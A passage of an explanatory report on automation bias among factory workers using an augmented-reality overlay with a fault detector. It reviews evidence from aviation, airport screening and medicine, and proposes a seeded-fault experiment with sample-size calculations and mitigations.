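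A completion mark indicates that a particular step is done, and aircraft have had similar marks for decades. Myers (2016), in *Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists*, explains that sensors confirm some items on Boeing's electronic checklist, and pilots cannot go past these until they are done. The aircraft may have no way to check other items. The bracket station has the same mix of checkable and uncheckable steps. Myers cites an unpublished Boeing simulator study in which electronic checklists reduced errors by 46% compared with paper, but warns that pilots may come to depend on them and monitor less actively.

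Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, had twelve airline crews fly a simulated trip with a paper checklist, an electronic one that required them to acknowledge each item, or an electronic one that marked completed items automatically. They report evidence of a possible drawback to having the checklist fully duplicate the crew's monitoring. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, conclude that crews gather less information when a checklist encourages them to rely on it for the aircraft's state instead of looking at the aircraft's systems.

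After simulated engine damage, five of the eight crews with an electronic checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with one of the four crews with a paper checklist. With so few crews, this difference could easily be due to chance. The error was also a wrong decision in an emergency, so it is weak evidence of whether a green mark stops people looking for a fault that the sensors can't detect.

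Software can also mark a step complete without checking directly for bad workmanship. In *IndustReal* (2023), a set of recordings for training such software, a step counts as complete only when the part is correctly installed, which includes tightening a nut. But the software's task does not include explicitly detecting steps done wrongly. The recordings contain 724 correct completions and 38 incorrect ones, so a recogniser that wrongly accepted all 38 would still be right about 95% of the time when it reported a step complete. A worker could have good reason to trust the recogniser and still get no warning about any of the 38 mistakes.

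Instructions that advance automatically can stop the worker from deciding when a step is finished, depending on what triggers the change. The piston system built by Delphin and colleagues can end a stage when the worker reaches for the next part, in which case the worker has already moved on before the display changes. It can also end a stage when it detects that a part has been put in place. The instruction could then change while the worker is still tightening a screw, and could draw them away before they test it.

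If a trial introduced all three signals together, their effects could cancel out. For example, a mark beside a hole might draw the worker's attention back to a crooked screw, while automatic advance gave them less time to inspect it. The AR trials above did not measure how each signal affects workers' search for unflagged errors.

### What workers can feel and hear

In the older experiments, people mostly had to check an aid against other information on a screen. An assembly worker gets some of the evidence needed to check the aid just by doing the job. A screw becomes harder to turn as it tightens, a connector clicks, and a part fitted the wrong way round may not go in.

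This should lower the risk, because people depend less on an aid when its output is easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that look for security flaws in software, cites evidence that explanations reduce people's over-reliance on AI when checking its answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. It also cites a review that names the effort of checking as a factor in automation bias among clinicians. Rosbach and colleagues note that hard-to-verify output may help explain why the bias appears even when people have only one task.

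Workers also get physical evidence before they see the green mark. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a worker feels 40 of every 100 loose screws while driving them, then finds half of the other 60 by testing with a tool. The worker catches 70% without the mark's help. If the green mark leads the worker to stop testing but doesn't affect what they feel, they catch 40%.

Thick gloves could remove much of that protection. If the worker feels only 10 of every 100 loose screws and testing still finds half of the others, the worker catches 55% without guidance and 10% with it. The loss grows from 30 to 45 percentage points, even though the mark changes the worker's behaviour in the same way.

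| | Own catch rate with testing | Own catch rate without testing |
|---|---|---|
| Bare hands | 70% | 40% |
| Thick gloves | 55% | 10% |

A closed cover can have a similar effect at a later station, because nobody there can see or touch the screws beneath it. Ear protection can hide a click, and a powered screwdriver can make it harder to feel the thread. In these cases, the worker is more like someone in front of a screen, so the older results should apply more closely.

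Many AR trials provide little evidence about this difference because their tasks didn't require tools. Büttner and colleagues chose a construction kit that needed no tools partly to avoid injuries and any effect of previous experience with tools. The AR trials above also did not vary gloves or covers, so they can't show how much physical feedback protects a worker from a misleading mark.

### Students, experts and people in a hurry

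Much of the classic evidence comes from students who had little to lose. Ziadeh and Knoche's survey suggests that this matters. They compared studies in which AI systems helped people analyse data, and grouped those that had looked for automation bias:

| Participants and task | Studies that found automation bias | Studies that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Online crowd workers, with no stake or knowledge in the task | 5 | 0 |
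| People with relevant expertise, on a task unlike their own work | 2 | 0 |
| People with relevant expertise, on a realistic task | 3, with much weaker evidence | 4 |

The groups add up to ten studies with automation bias, although the survey reports nine. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias came from people who had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

The pattern is clear, but it is weak evidence about the cause. The survey counts studies without combining their effect sizes, and a small study can miss a real bias. The tasks also differed, since most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict something uncertain, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. An assembly worker can check whether a screw is loose, which is another reason to expect less bias in assembly. The systems also generally gave people a recommendation to accept or reject, so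 the survey is better evidence about wrong advice than about missing advice.

However, faulty computer aids can also mislead professionals. Misplaced marks led airport screeners to miss more knives in realistic X-rays, and professional mammogram readers using software did worse on cancers it left unmarked than other readers did without it. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of healthcare studies, which found that wrong computer advice made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely.

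These results don't fully contradict the survey. The screeners had a realistic task but no real passengers to protect, so their incentives may have been weaker than at a checkpoint. Expertise may also help most when people can easily tell which problems the aid doesn't cover, as screeners could when their explosives detector didn't cover guns.

Factory workers' incentives may also be closer to those of crowd workers than the survey suggests. Ziadeh and Knoche argue that crowd workers put in less effort because they want to finish many tasks quickly. An experienced assembler who has to keep up with a line has a similar reason to hurry. The assembler may also never face the consequences of a loose screw, and real stakes will encourage workers to check only if those stakes affect them personally.

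Students may also represent some workers better than others. Daling (2024), in *Gear it up! Human Potential in Manual Assembly*, notes that people who train for assembly jobs include career changers and temporary workers. Büttner and colleagues write that changing demand regularly forces companies to train workers quickly, some of them unskilled. The student results may be a fair guide to how a temporary worker uses an overlay in the first week, but a much poorer guide to how someone who has fitted brackets for ten years would use it.

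Expertise and real consequences should lower the risk of automation bias somewhat. AR researchers have tested apprentices, nurses and construction workers, but those trials did not compare how many unflagged errors experts and novices found.

### Months of work instead of minutes

Laboratory sessions are short, and researchers usually include enough failures to count. The Lego experiment by Pietschmann and colleagues took about half an hour, including the questionnaires. The cockpit monitor failed several times in one session, whereas a factory worker may go for weeks without encountering an error that the system didn't flag.

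Suppose a worker fits 300 brackets per shift and tests every screw. If one bracket in 50 has a loose screw, the worker should find about six per shift. If the rate is one in 5,000, the worker would find one about every 17 shifts, and the testing would seem pointless in between. In the mammogram experiments, participants missed a much larger share of cancers when cancers were rare, so assembly workers should also be more likely to miss loose screws when they are rare. Rarity also makes an overlay seem more dependable than it is, because nearly every green mark appears on a bracket whose screws are tight.

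Months of practice could have the opposite effect if workers become better at recognising a bad joint and pay less attention to the overlay. Büttner and colleagues describe a field study by Funk and others in which projected instructions helped untrained workers while they were learning. Assembly took longer and felt more mentally demanding when experts used the system or when new workers kept using it after learning the task. Workers annoyed by the instructions may stop reading them but still glance at the green marks. Measuring time and mental demand can't show whether these workers also miss more errors.

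Sustained pace probably raises the risk of automation bias. In the pathology experiment, time limits increased the influence of the network's estimates, although the experts' own earlier estimates still had slightly more influence. Ziadeh and Knoche note that mental fatigue can lead people who search images or text to review only what the AI system has highlighted. But judging a single image under a time limit is very different from working eight hours on a line, and other research on time pressure has produced mixed results.

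Workers might also lose the ability to judge a joint for themselves, or never acquire it. Unlike reliance on the overlay, this problem would remain after the factory turned the detector off. Salmoni and colleagues proposed a closely related idea about how people learn movements in 1984. Their guidance hypothesis holds that frequent outside feedback improves performance during practice but can harm later performance without it. Learners who always get an answer from outside may pay less attention to their own senses.

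McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, explain the prediction that people who get feedback after every attempt will do better in practice, but worse on a later test of learning, than people who get it less often. Researchers call this a reversal effect. At the bracket station, a worker trained with a tightness signal on every screw would do well with the signal, but would be worse at judging tightness by feel than a worker who had seen it only occasionally.

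The evidence for a reversal is weaker than its place in textbooks suggests. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, a preregistered analysis, found no significant change in the effect of less frequent feedback between an immediate test and one about a day later. In *Autonomy support and reduced feedback frequency have trivial effects on learning*, people practised golf putting without being able to see the results, and the frequency of feedback made little difference. This is a fairly demanding test because they had few other ways of knowing how well they had done.

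An earlier analysis by Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) also found no general reversal. The reversal appeared only with particular laboratory tasks, extensive practice and "parameter learning", which means learning how to scale a movement, such as how much force to use. Tightening a screw by feel involves scaling force, and factory work provides plenty of practice. The hypothesis may therefore be more relevant to this job than its poor average record suggests, but this is speculation based only on the job's resemblance to the conditions described in the analysis.

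It also applies less directly to the bracket detector in the example, which gives no feedback on tightness. A worker could lose skill only by treating the green mark as a check of tightness, or by getting less practice at testing screws.

Research on AR training gives little sign of lasting harm. Büttner and colleagues analysed data from 24 people who learned a 23-step assembly from projected instructions with error messages, from a trainer or from a paper manual. A day later, the projection group was slower and remembered the task less accurately than the group with a trainer. A week after the first session, the groups did not differ in how accurately they remembered it. Daling found similar short- and long-term assembly performance after training with AR, virtual reality or video.

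These studies tested whether people could remember how to build something, but a person can remember every step and still be poor at noticing a badly fastened screw. Delphin and colleagues cite the guidance hypothesis as a reason for comparing three levels of help, but they didn't test what people retained. In Goh's luggage-search experiment, people who had lost an aid did better than people who had never had one. Loss of skill is a reasonable concern in long-term use, but there is much less evidence for it than for missed errors while an aid is running.

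### How far each finding transfers

The ratings below combine the strength of the original evidence with its similarity to assembly under an overlay.

| Finding | Transfer | Reason | Tested with AR guidance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People follow some wrong cues | Good | Headset experiments repeat the older result | Yes |
| People miss more problems of a kind the aid usually reports | Good in direction | The effect appears in students and professionals | Not in assembly with a working detector |
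| People look less for problems the aid never covers | Doubtful | Screeners still found guns and knives, but a green mark may seem to cover the whole step | Only in search tasks, with no clear effect |
| Wrong commands do more harm than wrong descriptions | Doubtful | One small pilot experiment supports it, and it did not test silence | Only indirectly, with mixed results |
| Experts on realistic tasks show less bias | Doubtful | Screeners and mammogram readers are partial exceptions | Not for unflagged errors |
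| Frequent feedback weakens later skill | Doubtful | The general effect is hard to reproduce | For remembering steps, not for finding faults |
| The exact fall in people's own catch rate | Poor | It depends on the task, physical feedback and how rare errors are | No |
| The effect of silence, applied to marks or automatic advance | Poor | Each signal may change checking differently | Not separately |
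| Performance when automation stops working and people take over | Poor | The overlay keeps working when it misses a loose screw | Not for this kind of failure |

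## How can a factory measure and reduce the problem?

A factory could measure automation bias at the bracket station by planting loose screws and counting how many its workers find with and without the detector's output. Because the factory knows where it planted the screws, it can get a count that the detector's log can't supply.

### A test with three groups

Researchers would randomly assign workers to ordinary instructions on paper or a monitor, fixed AR instructions in a headset, or detector-driven guidance in the same headset. The two headset groups see the same graphics for each step, so comparing them isolates the effect of the detector. Comparing the fixed-AR group with the group without AR shows whether the headset and graphics alone change how carefully people check.

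The detector should run in all three groups but display its results only to the workers with detector-driven guidance. For the other groups, a hidden log would record which errors the detector would have missed. Without this log, researchers could compare how often the groups catch loose screws, which the detector never flags, but not how often they catch the empty holes it occasionally misses in poor light.

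Every group would encounter some seeded errors that the detector can flag and some that it can't, much as Huegli and colleagues mixed bombs with guns and knives. Researchers could put a few look-alike parts in a bin to create errors it can flag. To create errors it can't flag, they could program a powered screwdriver to stop early on randomly chosen screws. This would leave loose screws in the worker's own work, and the camera wouldn't detect them.

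The worker would not have made a mistake, though, so the test would leave out cases where a false belief causes both the error and the failure to check. To cover these cases, researchers should also count errors workers make on their own. A screwdriver that records torque without displaying it would show how many screws workers left loose and how many they later tightened.

The main outcome is workers' own catch rate, the share of seeded loose screws that they tighten or report, without a warning, before the unit leaves the station. A factory needs stricter scoring than Skitka's, because a screw that a worker touches but leaves loose is still an escaped error.

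Inspectors would then check every unit with a torque wrench, without seeing the detector's log, the list of seeded errors or the worker's group. If they knew which units the detector had passed, they might check those less carefully, just as the workers might. The factory would use their counts to calculate the rates in the earlier formula for escaped errors, which shows whether guidance reduces the total.

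### How many seeded errors the test needs

Suppose that workers with fixed AR instructions catch 60% of the loose screws and workers with the detector catch 40%. The number of seeded loose screws needed in each group is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, n comes to about 97.

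The number of loose screws needed per group depends heavily on the size of the fall. Detecting a fall from 60% to 37%, as the cockpit experiment would suggest, requires about 73 per group, while detecting a fall from 60% to 50% requires nearly 390. Researchers should also choose the comparison between the two headset groups as the main one beforehand. If they test all three pairs of groups and divide the 5% significance level equally between them, they need about 130 loose screws per group to detect a fall from 60% to 40%.

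These figures assume that each result is independent, which is true if every worker encounters only one seeded loose screw. Results from the same worker tend to be alike, because a careful person may catch most of the faults and a hurried one may catch few. If each worker encounters m loose screws, researchers should multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ measures how alike one worker's results are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. The table uses an assumed ρ of 0.2.

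| Seeded loose screws per worker | Workers per group | Seeded loose screws per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 97 |
| 4 | 39 | 156 |
| 10 | 28 | 280 |
| 20 | 24 | 480 |

Adding more faults per worker soon stops helping. At this value of ρ, no number of faults would bring the requirement below 20 workers per group. Too many faults would also make loose screws unrealistically common and probably easier to find. Four per worker is a reasonable compromise. At 300 brackets a shift, with one seeded loose screw per 100 brackets, each worker would encounter four in less than two shifts.

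The three groups would still need 117 workers in total, more than many factories have on one job. A factory could have each worker use both kinds of headset guidance in random order, which needs fewer people. But a worker who finds a planted fault in the first half may check more carefully in the second.

### Planted threats in airport screening

Airports already plant known targets in live work through threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) also describes a message telling screeners when they have missed a projected image.

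Besides providing a measurement, threat image projection shows screeners threats more often and gives them feedback they would otherwise seldom get, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022).

The largest body of evidence comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system inserted a threat into 2.9% of bags, not far above the 2% of brackets with a loose screw in the earlier example.

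To find out whether the scores were dependable, the team split each screener's results into two halves and compared them. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people instead of chance. It grows with the number of projections according to the Spearman–Brown formula,

r₂ = kr₁ / [1 + (k − 1)r₁],

where r₁ is the reliability of the original score and r₂ is the reliability with k times as many projections. In the first half-year, 93 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. Reaching 0.9, the ideal when a score has consequences for an individual, took 357. By the last half-year, screeners found over 90% of the projections and their scores differed less, so the figures rose to 189 and 728. No screener saw 728 in that time.

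A factory can measure a station much better than it can rank the station's workers. If it planted three loose screws per shift, a worker would need about 33 shifts to encounter 100, and even 100 would not be enough evidence to send that worker for retraining. The exact numbers would differ in assembly, but scoring individuals would still be difficult.

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners' odds of passing these tests rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in their projection score. This is good evidence that planted targets measure a real ability. But screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a smaller share than they found of the projections. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners thought that about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic, so some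 projections were probably too easy. A seeded loose screw avoids this weakness because it is a real fault, like the items in the covert tests.

More importantly, the X-ray machines in the analysis had no automatic explosives detection. The analysis therefore shows how to measure how well people detect targets during live work, but not whether an aid makes them worse at it. A factory would still need the comparison group to find that out.

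### Does seeding change how people search?

Planting faults may make workers better at finding them, which is useful in production but complicates the measurement. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a letter T among letter Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. The researchers added 50 displays that gave feedback after each answer. These came either in one block, with a T in half of them, or scattered among the ordinary displays, with a T in all of them. Both versions helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any false alarms. Students also took about 8% longer to decide that a display had no T.

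When students looked for both T and O, and every added target was the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye-tracking in a later experiment showed that this was because students looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often, and didn't inspect more of the display.

If assembly works the same way, a factory that seeds only missing screws will train its workers to look for missing screws, which the detector already finds. The seeded errors should therefore be kinds the detector can't flag. The benefit might also be smaller than in the laboratory, because the scattered extra targets there raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, and no factory would plant faults that often.

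Seeding could make everyone in the three-group test more careful. The comparison between groups would still be fair if the effect were similar in each, but all the catch rates would probably be higher than in ordinary work.

### Safety and consent

A factory that tests workers with seeded loose screws has to recover every screw they miss. If workers with the detector catch 40% of 156 seeded screws, about 94 will leave the station still loose. Baggage screening tests avoid this problem because the bomb is a projected image that disappears when the screener presses the button.

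The safest units to seed with faults are those the factory will dismantle or scrap anyway. If that is impossible, a separate team should record each seeded unit's serial number, hold the whole batch, and release it only after correcting and accounting for every fault. The workers must not be able to recognise these units, so the team can't mark them with coloured stickers. Even with these precautions, the factory should not seed faults in joints whose failure could injure someone.

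Workers should know that the factory will plant faults, but not when or where. Huegli and colleagues explained the purpose and procedure of their experiment to screeners, who volunteered, gave written consent and took part during paid hours. The screeners also knew how often the detector found bombs and how often it gave false alarms. Announcing the planted faults may make workers more alert, but planting them secretly could damage workers' trust in management long after the test ends.

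Workers' consent to testing means less if the results affect their jobs. According to Buser and colleagues, EU rules require extra training for airport screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. A factory evaluating its overlay can report results by group and withhold individual scores from supervisors.

### Experiencing the aid's misses

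The best evidence for a training measure comes from Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). Engineering students monitored a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that announced and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail. During an hour of practice, half the students experienced two faults that the aid did not announce, and the researchers told these students afterwards how well they had detected them.

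In the main session, the aid correctly announced nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% failed to notice the tenth fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The students trained with misses had also checked the system more while the aid was silent, making 19 requests for information per minute, while the other group made 14.

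This is a large effect on the right outcome, but it comes from one event and 23 people. By the aid's second miss, the difference had almost vanished, with 22% and 18% failing to notice. The untrained students had apparently learned from the first miss during the session. A bracket worker wouldn't learn this way, because when nobody finds a loose screw, the work appears to have been done correctly.

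The training did not reduce commission errors. About 74% of the students followed a wrong diagnosis at the end, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training, in which people experienced wrong diagnoses. They then checked diagnoses more carefully but didn't check more when the aid was silent. Training at the bracket station should therefore include green marks over loose screws, with a trainer who reveals the fault afterwards. Practice with false red rings probably wouldn't be a substitute.

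The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The spacecraft experiment is compatible with that conclusion, since nearly one in five trained students still missed the fault. So is Skitka's second experiment, where a lesson about the two kinds of error reduced only commission errors. The spacecraft experiment did not test whether the effect of training lasts for months, so a factory might need to repeat the training.

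### Accountability and a second person

Studies disagree on whether accountability reduces automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (*Accountability and automation bias*, 2000) found that students made fewer automation-bias errors when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier and colleagues had earlier found no significant effect when they made professional pilots accountable. To hold workers accountable, a factory would also have to trace each loose screw to the person who left it, which means inspecting everything or watching workers more closely.

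Adding a second person made no difference to automation bias in Skitka's crews, but the co-pilots had 75 multiplication problems to solve as well as instruments to monitor. The result suggests that pairing two busy workers at a bench may not help, but it is little evidence about adding an inspector whose only job is to test screws.

### Checking before seeing the result

The overlay could withhold the green mark until the worker has tested each screw. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment by Buçinca and others in which measures of this type, such as having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Participants gave the most effective measures the lowest ratings.

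One study asked 34 people to write customer-support answers with help from a language model that sometimes included false statements. Adding steps meant to make people think first improved the overall quality of the answers but did not significantly reduce the harm from false statements. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's conflicting one to it.

A physical check is less prone to that problem, because a worker who finds a loose screw can tighten it before the overlay displays anything. The search experiments give some support for checking first, since novices missed fewer cancers when they searched before seeing the software's marks. But the worker has to actually do the check. If the overlay only asks the worker to press a button marked "checked", pressing it could soon become a habit.

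### Showing what the detector did not check

A simple change would be to add the words "tightness not checked" beside the green mark, which would correct workers who thought the mark covered the whole step. The airport screeners, who knew that their detector looked only for explosives, found as many guns and knives with it as without it. This supports the label only indirectly, because nobody compared detectors with and without one.

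A label showing workers what the detector doesn't cover may not be enough. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which an eye tracker showed people the parts of a display they had not yet looked at. This feedback didn't make their search more thorough or help them miss fewer rare targets. The experiments were about gaps in people's own searches rather than in a detector's coverage, but the result is a reason to test the label before relying on it.

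In experiments on two other display changes, a picture of the target helped students reject wrong cues, and prompts to reflect improved people's understanding, but neither experiment measured how many unflagged errors people caught.

### Testing the screws independently

A connected wrench with a torque sensor lets the system flag loose screws. In the original example with less checking, suppose that 20 of the 25 unflagged errors are loose screws and that the wrench flags 95% of them. If workers fix flagged errors as often as before, escaped errors fall from 23.75 to 9.5. Restoring workers' own checking to its unaided level, without the wrench, would leave 13.75. Even if the wrench made workers stop looking for unflagged errors, 10.7 would escape.

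The wrench should not depend on the camera software to identify which screw the worker has tightened, because a single tracking error could make the system count the same screw twice and mark a loose one green. The wrench removes most of the risk of missing a loose screw, but it won't find a cracked bracket, so a factory should still measure how well workers catch the remaining faults.

### Time, false alarms and monitoring

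If a worker fits 300 brackets per shift and each test takes 12 seconds, testing every screw takes an hour. Testing one bracket in ten takes six minutes but leaves the other nine untested. A torque sensor therefore looks like better value for a high-volume station, although it needs maintenance and calibration.

| Measure | Did people catch more problems that the aid missed? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
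| Experiencing misses in training | Yes, in one small experiment | Trainer's time and repeat sessions |
| Seeding known targets | Yes, but only similar targets | Slower checking and recovery of every fault |
| Accountability | Mixed results | Tracing errors to individuals |
| Checking before seeing the result | Mixed results | Up to an hour per shift |
| Lesson about the bias, "Verify" prompt or busy second person | No detectable change | Training, display space or another wage |
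| Reflective prompts | Not measured, but understanding improved | Reading time |
| Label for unchecked properties | Not measured | Display space |
| Torque sensing | Does not depend on the worker's search | Equipment and false alarms |

How much a false alarm disrupts work depends on what the system does next. *VIRTA-Yoke* (Leale, Cortina and D'Andrea, 2025) describes a prototype for a foundry that makes aluminium engine parts. A webcam checks threaded inserts, and the headset withholds the next step until the worker has corrected every detected error. This should prevent workers from ignoring correct warnings, but false warnings also stop the work. If a worker handled 300 good brackets in a shift and 5% triggered an alarm, the work would stop unnecessarily 15 times. The prototype's reported accuracy of 92% is weak evidence of how often this would happen, because the team had only 60 images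 and used most of them for training.

The same prototype shows how quality control can become surveillance. Leale and colleagues planned dashboards that would show managers how long each step took, any delays, workers' errors and estimates of their attention based on eye movements. Gaze data could help researchers study how workers check, but they are a poor basis for judging individual workers, who may look straight at a loose screw without noticing it or find one by touch.

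### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that human overseers can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the systems' output, which the Act calls automation bias. The original text applies this duty from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so a factory in late 2026 would need to check the amended text for the dates that apply to it. An overlay that only checks brackets would probably not count as high-risk. It could if it served as a safety component of machinery that needs outside certification, or if the employer used it to monitor and evaluate workers, which dashboards like those planned for the foundry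 might do. Even where Article 14 applies, the result of Skitka's lesson suggests that awareness may not be enough to prevent over-reliance.
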